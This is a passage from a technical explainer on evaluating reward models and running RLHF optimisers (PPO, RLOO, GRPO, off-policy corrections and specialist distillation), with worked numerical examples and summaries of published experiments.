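Public benchmarks can also leak into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second version of Skywork's 80,000-pair training set leaves out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished requests that people typed to a chatbot. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must give the good one the highest score. Guessing is therefore right 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two responses. A model that scored the good response above each bad one 90% of the time would score it highest only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent.

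| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | Score of Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that handles a risky request properly | 96.7 |
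| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | All the correct answers, without a strong preference among them | 81.2 |

The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, so this is the only domain that tests the size of reward gaps as well as their direction.

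The final score is the plain average of the six domains. Skywork's 84.1 is the highest score that Malik and colleagues list, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also the best result for a scalar model in the comparison published in *Skill-RM* (2026). Specialised judges do better in some domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge applying learned rubrics scores 81.9 on precise instructions, but only 72.4 on safety. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database has results for 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

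### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a high RewardBench 2 score leads to better responses. For the best-of-n trial, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from the supervised 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and had each of 113 reward models choose one. The average quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. They deliberately used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice hardly mattered.

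They also trained the same policy with PPO on 17 reward models, six of which are in the table. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the final column.

| Model that the reward model was trained from | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
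| Tülu 3, supervised | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3, supervised | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3, supervised | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3, supervised | Tülu, three epochs at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3, supervised | Tülu, with flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. PPO with a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by 6.1 points. The benchmark is useful for identifying very poor reward models, but without the three weakest of the 17, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7.

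Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to lineage, meaning the model each reward model was trained from. Reward models trained from the policy's own family, Tülu 3, worked well, while those trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct did not, even though the two share a pretrained model. Training a reward model only on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt performance. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy, rather than downloading the finished reward model. All the runs started from the same policy, so it is hard to know whether the lineage effect holds for others, and the experiment does not show what causes it.

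Other studies generally agree that benchmarks predict best-of-n results better than training results. *ToolRM* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a benchmark for software-tool calls and best-of-32 results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and found that accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality. Accuracy on a benchmark built for the cultural tasks explained more than 60%, so a close match between the test and the task seems to help a lot. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.37 between its own specialised benchmark and results after PPO.

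For reward models that write out a judgement, it may help to grade the reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also included the quality of the judge's reasoning correlated at 0.95.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of gradient training also depends on how far apart they are. They define the reward variance for a prompt x and a policy π as

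Var(x) = the average, over responses y sampled from π, of (r̂(x, y) − the average r̂ under π)²

The variance of the reward model's scores is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. It is large when the reward model clearly separates responses that the policy is likely to write. The scores of responses the policy almost never writes hardly affect it.

Suppose a policy gives four responses a probability of 25% each, and two reward models rank them in the same correct order. Scores for responses adjacent in the ranking differ by 1 under the first model and by 0.01 under the second.

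| | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 1.25 | 0.000125 |
| Probability of the best response, oracle with β = 0.02 for both | almost 100% | 46% |
| Same, oracle with β = 2 for the wide model and 0.02 for the narrow one | 46% | 46% |
| Same, after one gradient step with β = 0.02 for both | 35.0% | 25.1% |

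The Gibbs formula depends on reward and β only through their ratio, so if a developer makes β 100 times larger for the wide model, the planning oracle returns the same policy for both models. Reward variance alone doesn't help the oracle, because the oracle computes the optimum directly.

Gradient training reaches the final policy in steps. If each response has its own adjustable log-weight, a gradient step on the average reward changes that weight in proportion to π(y) × (r̂(y) − average r̂). For the best response, this is 0.375 with the wide model and 0.00375 with the narrow one. The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, since the policy still equals the reference policy. With β fixed, the narrow model trains the policy more slowly and also leads to a different final policy. Dividing β by 100 corrects the final policy but not the speed. The narrow model's objective is then exactly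 one hundredth of the wide model's, so the policy follows the same path but needs 100 times as many small steps.

Score normalisation removes differences that are only a matter of units. If we divide each model's scores for these four responses by their standard deviation, the two reward models become identical. But developers usually normalise over a broader set of responses. Suppose half of that set is nonsense, which the narrow model scores at −2. The standard deviation is then about 1, and dividing by it leaves the four good responses 0.01 apart. After this normalisation, reward variance measures how spread out a model's scores are for the policy's own responses, relative to their spread over the broader set.

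Multiplying all the scores by a large number does not solve the problem either. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change their results. They attribute this to noise in gradients estimated from samples, which scaling also amplifies. The widely used Adam optimiser also divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels a uniform change of scale.

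### The theorems

Razin and colleagues' first theorem puts a lower limit on training time. With rewards between −1 and 1, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by an amount Δ is at least

C × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and the result holds whether we measure the gain with the learned reward or the true one. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The proof first shows that low variance implies a small gradient. The gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small.

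The constant is

C = min(1 − e^(−Δ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8L²J²)

where L is the maximum response length in tokens and J limits how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. For responses of up to 500 tokens, 1/(8L²) is one two-millionth. The bound is therefore no use for predicting how long a run will take. It shows the direction of the effect, and the true effect can be stronger. In the four-response example, a 10,000-fold difference in variance raises the bound by a factor of about 22, while actual training without a KL penalty takes 100 times as long.

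*MMR1* (2025) gives a result in the other direction, that the expected gain from one gradient step is at least proportional to the reward variance. Much of this result follows from its assumption that high variance always comes with a large gradient.

The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by Δ, and a very inaccurate one with which it rises much faster. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. It still works because those few pairs all involve the response that training will favour.

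A more general version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracy levels, so at nearly every level the policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others. The result therefore doesn't mean that inaccuracy is helpful. Even the quick learning may take a long time, because the time limit for the inaccurate model is proportional to 1/π0(y), where y is the good response. This limit is very large when y is long, since any particular long response has a minute probability.

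According to the third theorem, the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that already writes the first response fairly often will learn quickly from the first reward model. With the second, nearly everything this policy writes gets the same low score, so learning can be arbitrarily slow. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes the second response, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for both policies.

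All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The first covers language models that generate text token by token, but the second and third cover only tabular policies, in which every possible response has its own parameter. Unlike a neural network, such a policy cannot learn from one good answer to write similar ones.

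### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to define the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and on-policy responses. A sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but compressed the gaps between their scores. After normalising all the scores, they trained the policy on each reward with RLOO for six epochs. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed model and the true reward.

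| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. That advantage did not last, because the true reward levelled off sooner with learned models and sometimes fell.

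After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical. The table also supports the preference for on-policy comparisons, which improved both variance and accuracy on the policy's own text, although a standard test on UltraFeedback would have ranked the model trained only on them last.

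In a second experiment, they used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, as expected from the third theorem. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but its low accuracy kept those gains from carrying over to the true reward. In terms of the shortfall formula, high variance helps reduce planning error but does not reduce overrating.

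### Which errors do harm

Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors are harmless and a few are useful. If a response scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it less likely, and how far below usually doesn't matter. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect for a limited time, although an exact planning oracle would find that response.

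An error in the reward model can help training when a mediocre response is common and the best one is rare. Suppose their true rewards are 0.8 and 1, and every other response gets −1. With these rewards, gradient training first moves probability to the mediocre response and can then stall there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

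Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure so as not to count a misranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and found that the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the original did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, and no low-compute measure can yet replace a trial with the actual policy.

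### Checks on the policy's own samples

The evidence favours testing a reward model on the prompts and policy it will be used with. A developer could proceed in this order:

1. Take a few hundred of the training prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the starting policy, at the temperature that training will use.
2. Normalise the scores as in training and calculate the reward variance separately for each prompt. Pooling the prompts would count the arbitrary constants between them as variance. As *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points out, a prompt whose responses all get the same reward provides no learning signal. Reading a few low-variance prompts will show whether the responses really are alike or the reward model is missing a difference.
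3. Have people compare pairs of these responses, including many of the top-scoring ones, and measure accuracy. With a Bradley–Terry model, also check the raw score gaps: a gap of 1 should correspond to a 73% preference. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that developers can overlook such calibration problems if they look only at benchmark performance.
4. Have independent raters compare each prompt's top-scoring response with a random one, without telling them which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the top-scoring responses don't win, there is little reason to optimise further.
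5. Run a short optimisation with each remaining reward model, and one with random rewards as a control. Have the raters compare every trained policy with the starting policy.
6. Sample new responses from the trained policies and repeat steps 2 to 4, because the reward model now has to judge different text.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, carried out the last two steps in mathematics, where an answer key can replace the raters. Their reward model, built by their own company, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the key. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on it for 100 steps raised accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training on the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so most of the gain came from the reward model. They also checked its estimates against the key for all 25,600 responses from the run,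 and the estimates stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy changed. But when they trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the estimates averaged 28%, while only 17% of the answers were correct.

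## Running the policy optimiser

Once a developer trusts a reward model enough to train on it, the policy goes through a loop that repeats hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each response. The software also records the response's probability under the reference policy, for the KL penalty.
3. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better each response or token was than expected.
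4. A gradient step makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
5. The updated policy writes responses to the next batch.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran this loop in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation. Each policy generated a million summaries in batches of 512, or about 1,950 iterations. No step in the loop calculates the Gibbs policy. The algorithm uses only the sampled responses, and the difficulty is getting a reliable update direction from them.

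### The policy gradient

Let R(y) be a response's score minus its KL penalty, β log [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)]. Training tries to raise the average of R under the policy. If ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the policy's parameters, then

∇(average R) = Σ R(y) × ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) × R(y) × ∇log π(y | x)

The last step holds because ∇log π = ∇π / π. It replaces a sum over all responses, which is too large to compute, with an average over responses drawn from the policy, which we can estimate from a batch of samples. REINFORCE uses this estimate directly.

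The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero. R's dependence on π through the penalty therefore adds nothing to the gradient on average. For the same reason, we can subtract any baseline b that does not depend on the response from R without changing the average gradient. The difference R − b is the advantage.

A good baseline greatly reduces noise. Suppose every response to a prompt scores between 100 and 102. Without a baseline, the update strongly pushes up every sampled response, so the result depends mostly on which responses the policy happened to write. With a baseline of 101, the update pushes down responses that score below 101.

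Lambert notes in his book chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that the main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate advantages and keep updates numerically stable.

### PPO

PPO estimates advantages with a value network, usually a language model about as large as the policy. After each token, the value network predicts the final reward from the text so far. PPO therefore needs four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network.

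Suppose a response has three tokens and a final score of 2, and ignore the KL penalty. The change in the prediction at each token, δ, shows whether that token was better or worse than expected. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the changes from each token onwards, multiplying by λ for every step into the future:

advantage of token t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
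|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted final score before the token | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Change, δ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With λ = 1, the advantage is the actual final score minus the prediction. This estimate is noisy, but the value network's errors about later tokens don't affect it. With λ = 0, the advantage depends on the next prediction, which is less noisy but often wrong, and token 2 gets a negative advantage even though the response turned out well.

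In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tried four values of λ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. They argue that a language model after supervised fine-tuning already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noise is less of a problem than in robotics. Response length probably matters too, because at the common setting of λ = 0.95, the final δ has a weight of only 7% at the first token of a 53-token summary and almost zero at the start of a 1,000-token answer.

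PPO's other addition is clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was new. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and ε is usually 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding further increases at 12%. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases at 8%. Taking the minimum makes the objective a lower bound on the unclipped one, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, so a token that has moved in the wrong direction still gets its full correction. Clipping limits movement within one batch, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference policy.

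Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their runs and that removing it made no meaningful difference. Their simpler policy-gradient methods beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, depending on the dataset and model.

### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) removes the value network. It samples several responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. Lambert points out that the gradient estimate stays unbiased because the baseline never includes the response's own reward. RLOO treats the whole response as one action, so every token gets the same advantage.

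GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save the memory and computation a value network needs. The paper adds that a reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every token.

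| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Value network's prediction | Average of the other responses | Average of the group |
| Advantage within a response | Varies by token | Same for every token | Same for every token |
| Clipped ratios | Yes | No | Yes |
| KL penalty | Part of the reward | Part of the reward | Separate term in the loss |
| Large models needed | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 5. RLOO compares the 5 with the average of 1, 2 and 2, which gives an advantage of 3.33. GRPO subtracts the group average of 2.5 from the 5 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.5, which gives 1.67. The table also shows the advantages when every gap between the scores is ten times smaller.

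| Score | RLOO | GRPO | Score with smaller gaps | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 2.35 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 2.45 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 2.45 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

For a single prompt the two sets of advantages are proportional, so they favour the same responses, but they differ in how much weight each prompt gets. A prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores barely affects the policy under RLOO, but affects it as much as any other prompt under GRPO. GRPO's weighting counters the slow learning that low reward variance causes, but it also amplifies noise. If four responses are equally good and noise makes their scores differ by a few thousandths, GRPO still treats one as clearly better. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid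 dividing by nearly zero. That helps only when the spread in scores is about as small as the constant.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the effective β from prompt to prompt, so it does not maximise J with a single β. It lets the policy move furthest, relative to the differences in reward, on prompts where the reward model's scores vary least between responses.

### A reproduction study

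Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 implementation details and trained Pythia policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

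Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence from the reference policy reached about 50 and 85, and they received a higher total reward than the successful runs, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The optimiser raised the reward as intended, and the fault lay in the reward model, which overrated strange text. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 77% for the largest ones. But the other two runs of the same size used the same settings and did not fail, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the settings are safe.

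Huang and colleagues tested only one of the PPO details separately. Their results show that the whole set works together but not how much each detail contributes.

### Settings that decide whether a run works

**Starting the value network.** Huang and colleagues started the value network from the reward model, as OpenAI had, arguing that this improves the first updates. But a reward model scores only finished responses, so its outputs partway through one are mostly meaningless. In one example, the output was −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end. A value network started this way will be badly wrong about partial responses until it has trained for a while.

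Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found that starting the value network from the reward model or from the supervised model led to similar results on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training the value network for a while before changing the policy helped more, and they recommend doing this instead of gradually raising the learning rate.

**Unfinished responses.** A response that reaches the length limit has no end-of-response token, so the reward model's score for it means little. Huang and colleagues gave every such response a fixed score of −1. This trains the policy to finish, and their final policies always did. The penalty needs to be below the score of an ordinary finished response, so the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. Huang and colleagues had shifted the scores so that human summaries averaged 0, but two finished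 summaries by their smallest supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 under the largest reward model. With scores like those, a fixed −1 would give the policy a higher reward for not finishing.

Many programmers make a related mistake earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, by also using the end-of-response token as padding. The training software ignores padding tokens, so the model never learns to end its responses.

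**Dropout** randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Huang and colleagues disabled it because it makes a token's probability change from one calculation to the next. The ratio ρ would then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty would be unreliable.

**Whitening** a set of numbers means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. PPO implementations usually whiten advantages over a batch. Unlike GRPO's normalisation, this divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so prompts with small reward gaps keep their small influence. Some implementations also divide the rewards by their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues found that this led to shorter summaries with a lower win rate. The difference in win rate largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length, so dividing the rewards mainly changed how much the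 policy wrote. Zheng and colleagues found that scaling rewards alone did not stabilise PPO, but normalising and clipping them stabilised it for a time.

**Averaging the loss.** GRPO's original formula averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. Suppose two bad responses both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token in the long response then gets a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one, so training discourages long failures less strongly than short ones. *OR Else* reports that a variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias in the original that can favour longer responses. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives every token equal weight, which fits the policy gradient better because log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens. However, a few very long responses can then dominate an update.

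**Learning rate.** Published values are very small: 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Zheng and colleagues, 10⁻⁶ for *DeepSeekMath* and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues used the same rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, without searching for a better one. These values are hard to compare because the batches and the number of updates per batch also differ.

**Group size.** *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, while many later experiments use 8. Two calculations show what larger groups offer.

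| Responses per prompt | Noise variance of RLOO advantages, relative to a perfect baseline | Chance that the group includes a response of a kind the policy writes 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 8% |
| 8 | 1.14 | 15% |
| 64 | 1.02 | 73% |

Eight responses per prompt already give a good baseline. Larger groups mainly improve the chance of sampling a rare response. For a fixed total number of responses, they also cover fewer prompts. A batch of 512 responses covers 64 prompts in groups of 8 but only 8 prompts in groups of 64.

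### Why on-policy training is not quite on-policy

The policy gradient assumes that the policy being updated generated the responses. In practice this is only roughly true, because of response reuse, asynchronous generation and numerical differences (*Regularized Score Centering*, 2026).

Reusing responses is the oldest of these sources of mismatch. Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues made four updates on each batch. Only the first update used responses from the current policy. Clipping is meant to limit the mismatch between the current policy and the one that generated the responses.

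Asynchronous generation became common as runs grew. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, but more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model released in October 2026. Generating responses takes much of that time. Some agentic coding tasks finish in minutes and others last for hours or days, so waiting for the slowest one would leave expensive hardware idle. Developers instead let some machines keep generating while others train. A batch can then contain text from several versions of the policy, sometimes within a single response.

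Numerical differences arise because developers usually run two separate programs, one built for fast generation and one for calculating gradients. The programs add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the result depend on the order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives the example of a 4-bit number format in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

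Such errors sound harmless, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that they can ruin a run. The researchers built a generator whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compared it with the popular vLLM software. Nothing else differed. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the run with vLLM improved at first and then declined after step 280:

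| | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| Exact match | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The average disagreement per token was tiny, though for a few tokens one program's probability was almost three times the other's.

Marek and Ryabinin explain why small errors add up. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training program gives token A a probability of 50%, but the generator produces it 60% of the time. Token A then gets more upward pushes than its probability warrants, and the policy moves towards 60%. When the developer copies the new parameters to the generator, the same bias makes it produce A perhaps 70% of the time, so the target keeps moving away as the policy approaches it. Learning from the text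 of a fixed model is more stable because the target doesn't move.

These experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made their mismatch severe. A short run against a reward model gives drift less time to build up. Still, InstructGPT's run lasted about 500 batches, longer than the vLLM run took to start declining.

### Correcting for the mismatch

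The classical correction is importance sampling, which weights each sample by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For a whole response, this weight is the product of all the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and one response can dominate the batch. Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids this, but it corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the chance of reaching the text before it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that the two versions are unbiased estimates of different quantities.

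Token ratios can still be very large for rare tokens. Truncated importance sampling caps them, for example at 2, and masked importance sampling drops tokens or responses with extreme ratios. Both reduce noise but add some bias, and a cap affects some tokens more than others. If the two programs disagree by 1 in log-odds, the ratio is about 1.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and about 2.7 for one with a probability of 1%, so a cap of 2 affects only the rare token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) therefore caps the disagreement in log-odds instead of the ratio, which puts less bias on the tokens the policy is unsure about.

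Two algorithms from 2025 change how PPO and GRPO use ratios. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives each response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. For the 1,000-token response above, this is 1.01, whereas the product of the token ratios is 21,000. GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens, so noise in one token has little effect. But the geometric mean is not a true importance weight, and it can hide a single extreme token.

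CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, keeps one weight per token. It caps the weight but continues to learn from the token, whereas PPO stops learning from a token once its ratio passes the clipping limit. For example, if the probability of a useful but rare token rises from 1% to 1.5% after the first update on a batch, the token adds nothing to PPO's gradient for the rest of that batch.

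None of these methods removes the pull towards the generator completely. Marek and Ryabinin's alternative, score centering, calculates that pull and subtracts it. In the example with two tokens, the expected push on token A's log-weight is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the method takes 0.1 away from each update. It needs the generator's probabilities for only the 128 likeliest tokens at each position and adds less than 1% to the running time. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model while making the generator's arithmetic less and less precise:

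| Precision of the generator | Score centering | Truncated importance sampling | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Stable | Stable | Stable, 58% training accuracy |
| 8-bit, with a 4-bit floating-point cache | 52% | 51% | Collapsed within 200 steps |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | 30% | 12% | Below 5% |

A smaller experiment updated the generator only every 64 steps. Score centering worked best there when combined with truncated or masked importance sampling. PPO's clipping handled the old responses but not the imprecise arithmetic, which suggests that one correction is not enough for both problems.

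*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found that truncating token weights and rejecting whole responses with a large total mismatch together came close to the exact-match run. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), however, truncation and masking sometimes only delayed the collapse, and the paper proposes changing the learning rate during training instead. Marek and Ryabinin suspect that many of these disagreements come from the length of the runs, since mild drift takes longer to do visible damage.

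### Training specialists and merging them

Many of the 2026 pipelines that train specialist models merge them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Lambert traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reasons for training specialists separately. Training on all domains at once can produce competing updates, and training on them one after another makes the result depend on the order.

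The specialists normally start from the same model, and the final model, or student, learns from them as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The software sends the response to the specialist for that prompt's domain.
3. At each position, the specialist gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training reduces the KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the specialist's.

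*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation and closely resembles reinforcement learning. It compares probabilities only for the token the student wrote, and uses log(specialist's probability / student's probability) as the advantage. If the student gave a token 50% and the specialist gives it 5%, the advantage is −2.3. If the specialist gives it 90%, the advantage is 0.59. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.

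The number and scope of the specialists vary. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. Those twelve don't all fit on the accelerators at once, so the system keeps one loaded at a time and swaps in the others as needed.

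Neither *Motif 3* nor *Solar Open 2* adds the original rewards during distillation. *Solar Open 2* argues that each specialist's probabilities already reflect its reward. Theory supports this in the ideal case where each specialist is the exact Gibbs policy for its reward. Imitating a specialist would then be equivalent to maximising J with its reward, because the planning error is β times the KL divergence from that policy. The student would be optimising a reward that changes with the type of prompt.

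Real specialists are not exact Gibbs policies, so the student also copies their planning errors. Many reasoning runs drop the KL penalty, as Lambert notes, so their specialists have no Gibbs policy to approximate. Routing also sends a request for both correct code and a tactful explanation to one specialist, and no single reward weighs the two goals against each other. The two-stage abstraction, with one reward and one optimisation, describes the training of a specialist fairly well but not that of the final model.

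It is also unclear whether specialists give better results than joint training. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a distilled student quickly approached the average performance of its four specialists and then stopped improving. Joint reinforcement learning was slower but finished about three points above that average. The study focuses on students learning from weaker teachers, which puts distillation at a disadvantage. Separate training does let teams build and test each specialist independently.

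### Warning signs in the logs

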